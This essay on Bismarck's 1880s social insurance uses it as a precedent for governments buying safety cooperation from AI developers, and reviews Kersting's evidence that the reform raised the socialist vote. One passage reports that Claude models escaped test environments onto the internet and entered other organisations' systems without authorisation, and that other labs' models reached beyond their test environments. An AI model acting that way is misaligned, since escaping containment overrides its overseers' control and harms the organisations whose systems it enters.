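# Bismarck's social insurance as a precedent for buying safety cooperation from AI developers

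## German socialism before 1880, today's AI developers, and what co-optation means

In the 1880s the German Empire began the modern welfare state by introducing compulsory insurance for workers against sickness, accident, disability and old age. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped, among other things, that the insurance would draw workers away from the socialist party, whose growth alarmed him and which he had already tried to suppress by law. Historians still disagree about whether it did.

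A few companies build the most capable AI models, and governments want those companies to take precautions. One way to get them to do so is to offer something in return, such as contracts or protection from lawsuits. Did Bismarck's attempt to buy cooperation with social insurance work, and does the answer have any implications for a government that wants to buy safety from AI developers? The first question is hard to answer because "work" can mean that the socialists lost votes or that they became less interested in revolution. The economic historian Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, suggests that historians reach opposite verdicts largely because they define success in these different ways.

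### The empire and its parliament

The German Empire was founded in 1871, when Prussia and the smaller German states united under the Prussian king, who became emperor. Under Article 15 of the constitution, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Constitution of the German Empire*, the emperor chose the chancellor. Article 5 required a majority for every law in both the Reichstag, the elected parliament, and the Federal Council, where the member states' governments voted. The chancellor did not need the confidence of a parliamentary majority, but the Reichstag had to approve the budget, according to *The Empire (1871-1918)*, a short history by the Bundestag, today's German parliament. As chancellor, Bismarck could therefore stay in office without a majority, but he could not legislate or spend without one. If the deputies refused him, the Federal Council could dissolve the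 Reichstag with the emperor's assent, and new elections had to follow within sixty days.

Men aged 25 and over could vote for the Reichstag, a wide franchise for the time, and the ballot was secret. German History in Documents and Images' *Electoral Law for the Reichstag of the North German Confederation*, which the empire took over in 1871, barred women, serving soldiers and anyone who had taken poor relief in the year before the election from voting. A labourer who took poor relief because he was ill therefore lost his vote. A candidate needed an absolute majority in his district, if necessary in a run-off between the top two, and deputies drew no salary. The law made no provision for redrawing districts as people moved.

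### The socialists to 1878

Two rival workers' parties merged in 1875 to form the Socialist Workers' Party, which renamed itself the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) in 1890. Socialist candidates had won 3.2% of the vote and two seats in 1871. They won 6.8% in 1874 and 9.1% in 1877, according to the corrected official figures in German History in Documents and Images. In 1877 they received 493,000 votes but only 12 of 397 seats. A proportional share would have been 36 seats, according to a handbook the party published for its voters in 1892, also printed in German History in Documents and Images.

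In its Gotha programme, the party called for reforms that, in Kersting's summary, included a ten-hour working day, a ban on Sunday work, more rights for trade unions and better education for young workers. It also called for the defeat of capitalism and the abolition of private property. Propertied Germans had reason to take these last two aims seriously. Workers had struck at least 530 times between 1871 and 1873, and the party's leader, August Bebel, had told the Reichstag that the battle cry of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871, would within decades be that of the whole European proletariat.

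On 11 May 1878 Max Hödel shot at Emperor Wilhelm I in Berlin. Six days later Prussia proposed a bill that would have let the Federal Council ban socialist publications and organisations, subject to repeal by the Reichstag. The socialist deputy Wilhelm Liebknecht protested that the government was using "the deed of a lunatic" to carry out a reaction it had long prepared. The Reichstag rejected the bill by 251 votes to 57, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Encyclopedia of Marxism*. According to the party handbook, only the conservatives and three National Liberal professors supported it.

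Then, on 2 June, Karl Nobiling shot and badly wounded the emperor. Bismarck blamed the socialists, though there was no clear evidence against them, and had the Reichstag dissolved. In the July election the two conservative parties gained 38 seats, the National Liberals lost 29, and the socialists slipped to 7.6% of the vote and nine seats. In *Speech against the German Social Democrats*, Bismarck defended action against the party that year by appealing to a "law of self-preservation" that compelled state and society to oppose it. On 19 October the new Reichstag passed a harsher bill, by 221 votes to 149, that no longer let it lift a ban. The Reichstag insisted that the law expire on 31 March 1881, but then extended it four times, until 30 September 1890.

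### What the anti-socialist law banned

The *Anti-Socialist Law*, reproduced in full by German History in Documents and Images, covered societies, meetings, publications and collections of money that served socialist efforts to overthrow "the existing political or social order". Kersting notes that the authorities banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications within a year, and made no distinction between agitators and clubs or unions that mainly gave their members economic help. The law's wording might have allowed them to spare peaceful reformers.

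An ordinary member of a banned society risked a fine of up to 500 marks or three months in prison. Its chairmen, speakers and treasurers, and anyone who lent it a room, faced between one month and a year in prison. Courts could authorize the police to bar convicted agitators from living in certain places, and could close the businesses of those who were innkeepers, printers or booksellers. In districts the authorities judged in danger, the government could, for up to a year at a time, require police consent for every meeting and expel people it considered a threat to order.

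Yet socialists could still vote, stand for the Reichstag as private persons and take their seats. Even in the endangered districts, meetings for an announced election did not need prior consent. The constitution protected deputies from prosecution for what they said in the chamber, and also protected truthful reports of public sittings, so socialists could speak more freely in parliament than outside it. If an independent, unregistered workers' mutual-support fund showed socialist aims, the police were at first to supervise it instead of closing it. A supervisor could attend its meetings, read its books, replace its officers and manage its money. Registered funds came under a separate law of 1876. Worker-run insurance therefore had a legal but precarious footing before Bismarck offered his own.

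By 1890 courts had sentenced about 1,500 people under the law to a total of more than 800 years in prison. Contemporaries already regarded the repression as a failure by 1883, when Bismarck's government began to add social insurance to it.

### Co-optation and its three targets

Social scientists call that addition co-optation. The American sociologist Philip Selznick, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), defined it as the process by which an organisation absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. The book is one of his two most-cited works, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), and later writers have applied the term to much more than leadership or policy-making roles. In the broader sense that fits Bismarck, co-optation means reducing the threat from a rival by giving it, or its followers,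 benefits or a place in one's own institutions. It is a trade, as the title of *Trading privileges for support* (2019), an article about rising states and international institutions, suggests.

Selznick's definition of co-optation focuses on a rival's leaders. A government that fears a movement can give the movement's leaders a post or a say over policy, and hope that office will moderate them. The risk is that they gain real influence. Selznick saw that an organisation could limit this risk by sharing public responsibility for power while keeping the power itself. But the leaders may stop cooperating if they notice this, or lose their followers if they don't.

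A government can also bypass the leaders and co-opt their followers. In *The Politics of Co-optation*, Spagat and Bertocchi (2001) built an economic model in which one group rules and a second threatens to overthrow it. The rulers reduce the danger by moving some members of the second group into a third, more benign one. They make fewer but more generous offers if the second group becomes better at upheaval, and more offers, each worth less, if it grows larger or more fragmented.

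The remaining target of co-optation is the rival's programme. When a governing party adopts a policy that a rising challenger is known for, political scientists call it an accommodation strategy. Its success depends on issue ownership, meaning voters' belief that one party is the most credible on an issue. Kersting sets out two opposed predictions. In the first, the government takes over the issue because it has more legislative experience and reaches voters more easily. In the second, voters doubt the sincerity of a government that has only just taken up the cause, and the challenger keeps the credit. Kersting adds that the challenger can make its own claim to the issue more believable by putting more emphasis on reform.

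Bismarck tried to co-opt the socialists' followers and programme, and used the anti-socialist law against their leaders. A government bargaining with AI companies would more likely start with the chief executives, and it would ask them for specific actions instead of trying to win over their supporters.

### The developers and what a government might want from them

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general AI models, and they include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. On 29 September 2026 these five and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signing followed a run of accidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered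 other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported models that reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A contract to buy safety cooperation would have to name specific acts, because "safety" alone is too vague. The most familiar of these acts is testing before release, in which the developer or someone outside it deliberately tries to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House internal and external testing of this kind, known as red-teaming, according to a report at the time by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy.

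An outside audit examines the company more than the model. The Joint Commitment has four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. Only the external auditor judges from outside the company, and that report still goes to the company's own board. A government could also seek incident reporting, which would share such information with officials or the public, as the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did.

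Security measures are meant mainly to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without having paid to develop it. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis of the 2023 promises, identifies insiders and foreign states as the likely thieves. It also mentions that the US government had already briefed leading developers on cybersecurity, a small example of officials giving the companies something useful.

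Finally, a developer may agree to delay a model. This is probably the most expensive item on the list, since competitors can take its customers during the delay. Some developers have nonetheless called for a slower pace, and Duball names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the most vocal.

### Why pay for what a government could order

A state that wants tests or audits can require them by law, as is usual for most dangerous industries. The first argument for paying developers instead is that the people who understand a new model best work for the company that made it, and officials may not know what to demand. President Trump gave a version of this argument after the September meeting, when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". But officials who cannot examine a model well enough to regulate it will also struggle to tell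 whether they have received the safety they paid for.

Speed also matters. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technical advances, along with a consensus that remained "elusive", had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. An agreement takes less time than a statute, and the parties can revise it without a vote. But relying on agreements can become a habit. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress was at an impasse and the White House was collecting signatures again.

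That impasse points to a legal limit on presidential orders, since a president who wants binding national rules generally needs Congress to pass them. The states have meanwhile legislated mainly on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions. In the American case, unwillingness to regulate matters at least as much as inability. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that the vice president, at the signing, advocated working with the companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

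Governments also fear falling behind other countries. A national rule burdens the companies it covers but not their foreign competitors, so officials may worry that a strict rule would give a rival state the lead. Despite his warnings, Amodei spoke after the meeting of the need to "win safely". A subsidy or contract could cover part of what a precaution costs a domestic company, which makes it easier to accept than an order. But it would not slow foreign developers, and money may not make up for a lead lost to a long delay.

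Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the voluntary approach. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the companies make the unsafe decisions and the American public suffers the consequences.

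## The insurance laws and the reasons Bismarck gave for them

Between 1883 and 1889 the Reichstag passed three laws that created German social insurance. The laws fell short of what Bismarck had wanted to offer workers. His speeches, drafts and private remarks show that he hoped to win workers away from the socialists in return, but that he also had other reasons for the offer.

### What workers paid and what they received

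Dawson (1890), in *Bismarck and State Socialism*, summarized the terms for English readers in the year Bismarck left office.

| | Sickness (1883) | Accident (1884) | Disability and old age (1889) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had cover | Workers in industry and trade | Industrial workers at first; transport, building, seafaring and farm workers by 1888 | Nearly all wage earners over 16 who earned less than 2,000 marks a year |
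| Who paid | Workers two thirds, employers one third | Employers | Workers and employers half each, plus 50 marks a year from the empire for each pension |
| What it paid | Treatment, medicine and at least half the local wage, for up to 13 weeks | From the 14th week, up to two thirds of wages; pensions for widows and children | A pension from the age of 70, or after permanent loss of the ability to work |
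| Who ran it | Parish, local, factory, guild and other funds | Employers' trade associations | Regional institutions under the Federal Council's supervision |

Sickness insurance was the least novel of the three laws. A Prussian law of 1854 had provided for compulsory sick funds in various industries, and by 1875 Germany had an estimated 12,000 relief societies with two million members. The new law, in force from December 1884, made membership compulsory across industry and trade. A worker became a member by taking a job, and his employer paid the whole contribution and deducted the worker's share from his wages. Farm and forestry workers were not included until 1911, according to *Gesetz über die Krankenversicherung vom 22. Mai 1883*, a page on the German trade-union history site Gewerkschaftsgeschichte.

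Contributions usually came to between 1.5% and 2% of the average wage in a worker's fund. At 2%, a factory worker who earned an average wage of 3 marks a day and worked 300 days a year would have paid 12 marks a year, and his employer 6. If he then fell ill for six weeks, or 36 working days, he would have received nothing for the first two days and 1.50 marks for each of the other 34. The total of 51 marks would have replaced a little under half of the 108 marks he lost in wages. The fund would also have paid for his doctor and medicine. He would have needed more than four years to contribute as much as he received in cash.

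Members of parish funds could receive less, because those funds paid half the local wage of an ordinary day labourer. Where that wage was 2 marks a day, a member received 34 marks for the same illness. Kersting judges that sick pay was barely enough to live on.

Accident insurance took over in the fourteenth week. If an accident left the same worker permanently unable to work, he received 600 marks a year, two thirds of his wages. If it killed him, his widow received 180 marks a year and each child under fifteen 135 marks, up to a family limit of 540. Workers could claim even when their own carelessness had caused the accident. The trade associations charged each firm according to its wage bill and the danger of its trade, which gave employers some reason to prevent accidents. But because of the thirteen-week wait, the sickness funds paid for shorter injuries, and most of that money came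 from the workers.

The pension law covered the widest range of workers. Its first section, as printed in the Crefelder Zeitung's *Das Invaliditäts- und Altersversicherungs-Gesetz*, lists labourers, assistants, journeymen, apprentices and domestic servants. A worker in the highest of the four wage classes paid 15 pfennigs a week, or about 7 marks in a contribution year of 47 weeks. After thirty such years he could draw 191 marks a year from the age of 70, about a fifth of the annual wage the law assigned to that class. In the lowest class the pension was only about 106 marks, nearly half of which came from the empire's flat subsidy of 50 marks. A worker could qualify for a disability pension after only five years, and in the highest class he would then receive about 141 marks a year.

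### What Bismarck said he wanted

The government was open about its political purpose. In the speech from the throne in February 1881, it presented accident insurance as a complement to the anti-socialist law and said that many injured and aged workers had been driven to the socialists because they were poorly provided for. In a memorandum on the bill the following month, it argued that people without property should learn from "evident and direct advantages" to see the state as serving their interests too, not only protecting the better-off.

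The emperor repeated the argument in a message of 17 November 1881, which Bismarck read to the Reichstag because Wilhelm I was ill. The message, translated in German History in Documents and Images as *Kaiser Wilhelm I's Royal Proclamation on Social Policy*, said that curing social ills required both "the repression of Social Democratic excesses" and the "positive promotion of workers' welfare". The emperor hoped to leave his country "new and lasting guarantees of internal peace". He promised a revised accident bill and a sickness bill, and declared that people unfit for work through age or disability had a claim to more help than they had so far received. He added that these measures would require substantial funds. Two days later the Daily Telegraph of Napier, New Zealand, reported under the heading *Berlin* that the insurance would "counteract the growth of Socialism", so German workers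 almost certainly understood that aim too.

Bismarck himself was blunter. In 1881, as Kersting translates him, he wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". In a later speech, quoted in Macmillan's textbook chapter *The German Empire*, he told his listeners to give the working man work while he was healthy, care when he was sick and maintenance when he was old. The socialists would then "sound their bird-call in vain".

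Bismarck gave the fullest account of his reasons on 15 March 1884, in *Bismarck's Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers' Compensation*. He said socialist leaders would resist any improvement because "dissatisfied workers are just what they need". He therefore placed no value on their objections, but would have placed a very high value on objections from workers in general. He thought the party owed much of its success to the state, which had left a vacuum for agitators to fill. He also described the insurance as a debt, because the government had promised to improve workers' lives when it proposed the anti-socialist law. He thought it unjust to hinder workers' self-defence while doing nothing about the causes of their discontent, and he hoped the state could eventually give up the anti-socialist law.

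Here Bismarck describes his own attempt to co-opt followers. But in the same speech he also appealed to the duty of every state to care for its helpless citizens, reminded the deputies of his earlier phrase "practical Christianity", and argued that private insurance cost too much and made German exports more expensive. He needed votes from conservatives, Catholics and liberals, and he had arguments for each of them. In 1885 he conceded in parliament that even the modest social reforms made so far would not exist without social democracy and the fear of it. This remark is more convincing because it gave his opponents part of the credit and did not help him.

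In March 1881 Bismarck told the Reichstag that it might take a generation to decide whether his aims could be achieved.

Bismarck took over the part of the socialist programme that interfered least with how employers ran their factories. The Gotha programme had also called for a ten-hour day and a ban on Sunday work, and he declined throughout the 1880s to legislate for either. He argued that shorter hours would mean lower wages or higher costs, and asked how heavily the state could burden industry "without killing the hen that lays the labourer's golden egg". He professed sympathy with Sunday rest, but first wanted proof that workers would accept the loss of pay. In 1885 the socialists introduced a bill for a ten-hour day, an eight-hour day underground and labour chambers with equal numbers of employers and workers. The Reichstag sent it to a committee, and it went no further.

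### The subsidy he lost and the adviser who disagreed

Bismarck had wanted to give workers public money from the start. His 1881 accident bill would have had an imperial office run the insurance and the empire pay a share of the premiums alongside employers and workers. Horn and Kevins, in *Problem Pressure and Social Policy Innovation* (2018), describe a plan in which the empire covered the lower-paid workers, who would have paid nothing themselves. Bismarck told the Reichstag that he would not have the courage to compel anyone to insure "if I had nothing to offer in return". He also considered the subsidy crucial to his aim of creating "state pensioners". A worker whose benefits came from his own wages and his employer had little reason to thank the empire for them.

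The Reichstag refused to pass the bill as proposed. The Catholic Centre Party, whose votes Bismarck needed after he broke with the liberals in 1878, led the resistance to a central imperial office. Left-liberals also opposed the office, along with compulsory insurance, the exclusion of private insurers, and funding from a central government that Prussia dominated. The leader of the Radicals, the main left-liberal group, called the bill "even worse than Socialism". A Reichstag committee removed the subsidy, made employers pay two thirds of the premium and workers one third, and transferred the insurance to the individual states. The Reichstag passed this version, but Bismarck preferred no law to this one and had the Federal Council reject it.

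Bismarck tried again in 1882. He now called the imperial office "too bureaucratic" and replaced it with self-governing trade associations, which suited Catholic ideas about how society should be organised, but he kept the subsidy. That bill also failed. The Reichstag passed a third version in 1884, by 152 votes to 77, after the government had reduced the empire's part to a guarantee in case an association became insolvent. Bismarck did not get an imperial contribution until 1889, when the Reichstag approved the 50 marks a year for each pension. By then the states no longer objected to imperial money as long as they administered the scheme, and Bavaria led a successful effort to secure that role for them.

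Theodor Lohmann, a senior official and one of Bismarck's main advisers on the bills, had also pressed for reform since 1878, but he favoured independent insurance bodies over Bismarck's centralised scheme. Without Bismarck's knowledge, he wrote the long waiting period into the accident bill, partly because he hoped the gap in coverage would create "irreversible" pressure to fill it. The sickness law filled it, building on the existing funds much as Lohmann wished. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index to the Reichstag's debates, *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, lists him speaking on many clauses of the sickness bill, from compulsion to the size of contributions.

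Kersting calculates that sickness insurance accounted for 89% of all social insurance spending before 1890. Most of what workers received while Bismarck was chancellor therefore came through a law closer to his adviser's ideas than to his own, and from funds to which the empire paid nothing.

### Other explanations of the laws

Some historians attribute the laws less to socialism and more to the failings of the law on industrial accidents. Since 1871 workers in factories, mines and quarries and on the railways had been able to claim compensation for injuries, but they had to prove that the employer was liable. Employers often tried to show that the victim had been careless, and few workers could afford the lawsuit. An injured man might have to rely on favours. German History in Documents and Images' *Ein Arbeitsunfall* reproduces a letter of August 1883 in which a Hamburg shoemaker, after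 an accident at work, asked a senator for a menial job that paid far less than he had earned before.

The government could have closed this gap with stricter liability or proper factory inspection, but Bismarck and most industrialists opposed both. They preferred insurance, which removed the need to argue over blame after each accident. This explains why the government began with accident insurance and why large employers supported it. It does not explain old-age pensions, which had nothing to do with liability. It also does not rule out the political motive, since Bismarck counted such grievances among the "just complaints" that gave the socialists their best arguments.

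The cost of poor relief is a second possible reason for the laws. Local relief dated from a time when people stayed where they were born, but industrial workers moved around to find jobs. In March 1881 Bismarck said that he wanted "to relieve the parishes of a large part of their poor-law charges". He would have had this reason even without a socialist party, so it weakens the co-optation reading, particularly for disability and old age. But he could have spread the cost of relief over larger districts, as he suggested, without giving workers a legal right to anything. A wish to change how workers saw the state explains that right better than a wish to save money does. The right may also have had an awkward side effect, because a worker who could manage on sick pay did not need poor relief and so did not lose his vote.

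The explanation that Bismarck was using insurance to build institutions is the hardest to reconcile with a simple bribe. His staff had produced a paper on social insurance in 1866 and held a conference on the subject in 1871, years before the socialists united in one party. Horn and Kevins argue that rapid industrialisation had overwhelmed the existing funds, which were often hard to join and sometimes insolvent, and that many workers lost their cover when they moved. By the early 1880s nearly every party accepted that workers needed insurance, and they disagreed mainly about who should run it. Horn and Kevins think Bismarck's wish to win over the working class cannot by itself explain such broad support or the form the laws took.

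Bismarck also had plans for the trade associations that went far beyond insurance. Bowen's *Monarchical Socialism* quotes him telling a colleague in 1883 that accident insurance was secondary and that his main purpose was to found "corporative associations" that would gradually take in all the productive classes. In a newspaper article ten years later, he wrote that such bodies could have become the basis for choosing a national parliament. Most of the German historians Bowen cites believe he ultimately hoped to replace the Reichstag with a chamber of this kind.

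If Bismarck's 1883 remark is accurate, the accident law was aimed at least as much at parliament as at the socialists. The remark deserves weight because he made it to a colleague and had no vote to win by making it, but it is a single remark that Bowen takes from a later book about Lohmann. In any case, the associations could do little to attach workers to the state. Bowen describes them as including workers, but in Dawson's more detailed account the members were employers, and workers' representatives sat only on the imperial body that supervised the associations.

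State-building and co-optation partly overlap as explanations, because Bismarck wanted workers to become "clients of the state", which would have both strengthened the young empire and weakened the socialists. The rival explanations therefore cast little doubt on his own wish to co-opt workers. They cast more doubt on the idea that fear of socialism got the laws through the Reichstag, where many deputies voted for accident and sickness insurance because they thought the old arrangements had failed.

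### Why the socialists voted no

The socialists voted against all three laws. Dawson places them in the majority that passed the sickness law by 216 votes to 99, but this must be a mistake, since both Kersting and Gewerkschaftsgeschichte list them among its opponents.

The socialists did not object to state insurance as such. Bebel had spoken in favour of it in 1879, and in 1881 socialist deputies tried to extend the accident bill to men and women in every kind of work and to make employers pay the whole premium. The Reichstag voted this down, and the socialists called the remaining bill a "bastard form of Socialism". Kersting likewise concludes that they supported social reform in principle and wanted a broader law. The later laws gave them more to complain about. Workers paid most of the cost of their own sick pay. Under the 1889 law, a widow received a refund of half the contributions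 but no pension, and few labourers could count on reaching 70, the pension age.

The socialists also distrusted the government that made the offer. In 1884 the socialist deputy Georg von Vollmar suggested that the government had introduced accident insurance to gain support for the anti-socialist law. Bismarck denied this, but he was asking for the cooperation of a party whose meetings and newspapers he had banned.

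Tactics also played a part. Kersting describes a dilemma in which supporting the laws would have drawn the party into institutions it partly opposed, while outright opposition would have helped the government take the credit. Workers still got the insurance when the party voted no, because the laws passed anyway. Jacobin magazine's *Why the Early German Socialists Opposed the World's First Modern Welfare State* presents the votes as a refusal to trade freedom for bread. That may be true of some deputies, but their amendments look like attempts to get better terms.

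### What the insurance did for workers

Sickness insurance raised the life expectancy of blue-collar workers, mainly through better medical care, according to research by Bauernschuster and colleagues (2020) that Kersting cites. Sick pay was so low that access to a doctor may have been the more valuable part of the benefit.

The financial gain is less certain. The benefits amounted to an addition to wages, but workers and employers paid for them jointly, and Kersting considers it unclear whether the insurance redistributed any income. Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Streb studied deposits in Prussian savings banks in the late nineteenth century and found that social insurance considerably reduced private savings, so part of the new protection replaced money that families would otherwise have put aside. But they also conclude that voluntary savings would have been far from enough to protect workers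 in sickness and old age.

Bismarck would probably not have regretted the lost savings, because he wanted workers to look to public institutions for their security. But a worker could accept the doctor and the sick pay and still vote for a socialist by secret ballot. Bismarck's speeches and the statutes show what he hoped for and what he was able to offer, but only the voters' behaviour can show whether the offer changed any minds.

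## How the insurance affected the socialist vote

The average socialist vote share in Prussia's 229 constituencies fell from 5.6% in 1877 to 2.8% in 1881, three years into the anti-socialist law. It recovered to 4.8% in 1884, the first election after the Reichstag passed the sickness and accident laws, and reached 12.5% in 1890. These figures give no sign that Bismarck's offer won workers away, but industry was growing quickly, and the socialist vote might have grown even more without the insurance. Only blue-collar workers were eligible for the insurance, and they were also the socialists' main voters, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of having more workers.

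Kersting found a way around this problem and was the first to estimate how much the insurance affected the socialist vote.

### Workers who were insured already

About 35% of Prussia's blue-collar workers had sickness insurance before the 1883 law made it compulsory. Kersting calculated this mainly from an official 1876 census, which the government ordered because it was worried about the socialists. The census listed 2,067 larger firms that insured 361,574 employees. He added about 142,000 workers in smaller factories and 157,000 in the crafts, and he counted every miner as insured because the miners' guilds had long required it.

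Before the new law, insurance coverage varied by trade, from about 61% of textile workers to only 18% of workers in building and timber. The law therefore changed more in towns of builders than in towns of weavers. For each constituency, Kersting calculated the share of the whole population who were blue-collar workers without existing insurance. By this measure, the law newly insured 5% of the population in the average constituency, with a range from 1.3% to 14.6%.

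The comparison would be misleading if employers had offered insurance to fight socialism, because cover would then have been most common where the party was strongest. Kersting thinks this unlikely, because firms had long used insurance to keep workers loyal and productive, and membership grew little before 1876, while the socialist vote was rising.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a town of builders and a town of weavers have the same share of blue-collar workers, and the law newly insures 7% of the people in the builders' town and 5% in the weavers' town. The socialist vote then rises by 3 points in the builders' town, from 3% to 6%, and by 1.5 points in the weavers' town, from 4% to 5.5%. The builders' town has 2 points more newly insured people, and its socialist vote rises by 1.5 points more, which is 0.75 points of extra vote for each extra point of people insured.

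Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of lasting differences between the two towns, such as an old tradition of radicalism among the weavers, and of events that changed the vote equally in both, such as a national scandal. It works only if the vote in both towns would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe this directly, but it is easier to believe if the towns' votes had moved together in earlier elections.

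Kersting made this comparison across all 229 constituencies and the seven elections from 1874 to 1890. In a slightly condensed form, his equation is:

Vᵢₜ = αᵢ + θₜ + γₜNᵢ + δₜBᵢ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

V is the socialist share of the vote in constituency i at election t. The constant α captures each constituency's lasting character, and θ captures the national mood at each election. N is the share of the population that the law newly insured. The main coefficient, γ, is the extra change in the socialist vote since 1881 for each additional percentage point of N. B is the share of blue-collar workers, and its coefficient δ can also differ at every election, so a general movement of workers towards the socialists is not counted as an effect of insurance. X is a set of further controls, including the share of Protestants and whether the authorities had banned a socialist organisation in the constituency.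 ε is the unexplained remainder.

The 1881 election is the baseline because it took place a few weeks before the emperor's message announcing the sickness bill. Voters in 1881 already knew about the accident bill, but that bill concerned industrial workers whether or not they had sickness insurance, so the blue-collar term should absorb most of its effect. Kersting left out the 1871 election because there were still two socialist parties, one of which supported Bismarck and German unification. He stopped at 1890 because the pension law would have confounded later results.

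### The socialists gained most where the law insured most people

Before the reform, the socialist vote followed similar trends in constituencies with many and with few uninsured workers, and γ is close to zero for 1874, 1877 and 1878. It then rises to 0.745 in 1884, 0.829 in 1887 and 1.451 in 1890. When Kersting pooled the elections into one period before the reform and one after, each extra percentage point of newly insured people added about 0.81 points to the socialist vote, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

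Men over 25 made up only about a fifth of the population, so 1% of the population could be as much as 5% of the electorate. The result therefore does not mean that 81% of newly insured workers became socialists, since a minority would be enough to produce it.

To show the size of the effect, Kersting compared two imaginary constituencies with the same share of blue-collar workers but a 2.15-point difference in the share of newly insured people. This difference is one standard deviation, roughly how far a typical constituency was from the average. Multiplying it by the 1884 estimate of 0.745 gives the socialists an extra 1.6 points in the constituency with more newly insured people, about 80% of their average gain of 2.05 points between 1881 and 1884.

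Kersting's calculation of that percentage compares one constituency with another and does not show how much of the socialists' gain the insurance caused. *How Bismarck's Welfare Reform Boosted Support for the Socialist Movement*, a Berlin School of Economics summary for general readers, nonetheless describes the effect as "large enough to explain most of the increase" in the socialist vote. Multiplying 0.745 by the average newly insured share of 5 points instead would attribute 3.7 points to the insurance, more than the socialists gained. The same calculation for a standard deviation in 1890 gives 3.1 points, about a third of the party's rise since 1881.

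The two parties in Bismarck's coalition, the conservatives and the National Liberals, lost about 1.5 points for each one-point increase in the share of people newly insured, though this finding is weaker because the margin of error just includes zero. Turnout barely changed, so the socialists probably took votes from other parties instead of bringing new voters to the polls. Socialists came first or second slightly more often, but Kersting found only weak evidence that they won more seats, so in the short run the backfire reduced Bismarck's popularity more than his control of the Reichstag.

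Kersting also looked at the trades separately. Clothing workers and textile workers were similar people, but only 19% of clothing workers had insurance before the law. After 1883 the socialists gained in places with many clothing workers and hardly at all in places with many textile workers. They gained most in places with many building and timber workers, who had the least insurance. Insurance probably explains this pattern, since any other cause would have had to vary across the trades in the same way by coincidence.

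The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 1884 estimate fell to 0.47 in one of Kersting's checks for other social divisions, and to 0.32 when he used a different method to assign existing insurance to constituencies, but both figures are still clearly above zero. The socialists did not gain simply by standing in more places. They received no recorded votes in at least half of the constituencies in 1884, but Kersting found no consistent link between newly insured workers and the presence of a socialist candidate.

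### What differences between constituencies leave out

If the insurance made workers everywhere a little less inclined to vote socialist, θ would absorb the change and Kersting's method would not detect it. Kersting accepts that he cannot say how the socialists would have done without the reform. The laws could therefore have reduced the party's vote overall, and reduced it least where they insured the most people. That would require workers who gained little from the laws to have been more grateful for them than workers who gained a lot, which is possible, but I know of no reason to expect it.

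The study also covers only Prussia and only sickness insurance. Prussia had about two thirds of the empire's population but did not include the Kingdom of Saxony, one of the party's strongholds. Sickness insurance was the largest and most visible of Bismarck's schemes, since workers often fell ill and rarely had serious accidents. But accident insurance cost workers nothing, and they may have liked it better. Kersting's results for blue-collar workers as a whole show no clear break in 1884, so they provide no evidence that accident insurance moved many votes in either direction.

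The 1884 gain came in the October election, before the sickness insurance began in December, so nobody had yet received sick pay under the new law. Workers can only have been reacting to the law itself and to the argument about it. This counts against explanations based on the law's economic effects. Kersting also found no sign that migration, jobs, wages or the growth of large firms explained the later gains.

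Resentment may also have contributed to the socialist gains in 1884. Newly insured workers were about to have contributions deducted from their wages, and anger about this would have raised the socialist vote in the same places. Vote totals cannot separate that anger from a belief that the socialists deserved the credit for reform. By 1887 and 1890 workers had experienced both the deductions and the sick pay, and the estimated effect on the socialist vote was larger than in 1884, so the benefits evidently did not win them back.

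### Who got the credit for reform

Kersting prefers the explanation that the socialists kept the credit. The political scientist Bonnie Meguid predicts that a government can take over a challenger's issue, and that this works best if the government acts early. Bismarck should have done well under her theory, because he acted within a decade of the party's founding and passed laws, while most governments only change their platforms.

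The opposite prediction is that the challenger keeps the issue. It draws on work by John Petrocik and Alberto Alesina on why parties campaign on the issues that fit their established image. Kersting's results fit this prediction better, but he infers from the votes that the socialists owned the issue and has no direct evidence of what voters believed.

The 1884 campaign offers some indirect evidence. In their election appeal, the socialists asked anyone who wanted "real social reform" to vote for them, and dismissed the government's "dubious social experiments". They also often cited Bismarck's admission that fear of social democracy lay behind the reforms. In 1886 the head of police, who had no obvious reason to flatter the socialists, reported internally that the party was gaining influence among workers partly because it could credibly claim to have brought about the reforms.

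The recent studies of other parties that Kersting reviews have mixed results. In a Danish survey experiment, the left gained more voters than it lost by taking a harder line on immigration. Other researchers found that mainstream parties rarely weaken the radical right by copying it. Bismarck's failure is therefore not a general rule and may have depended on how the socialists responded.

### Worker-run insurance and the turn to reform

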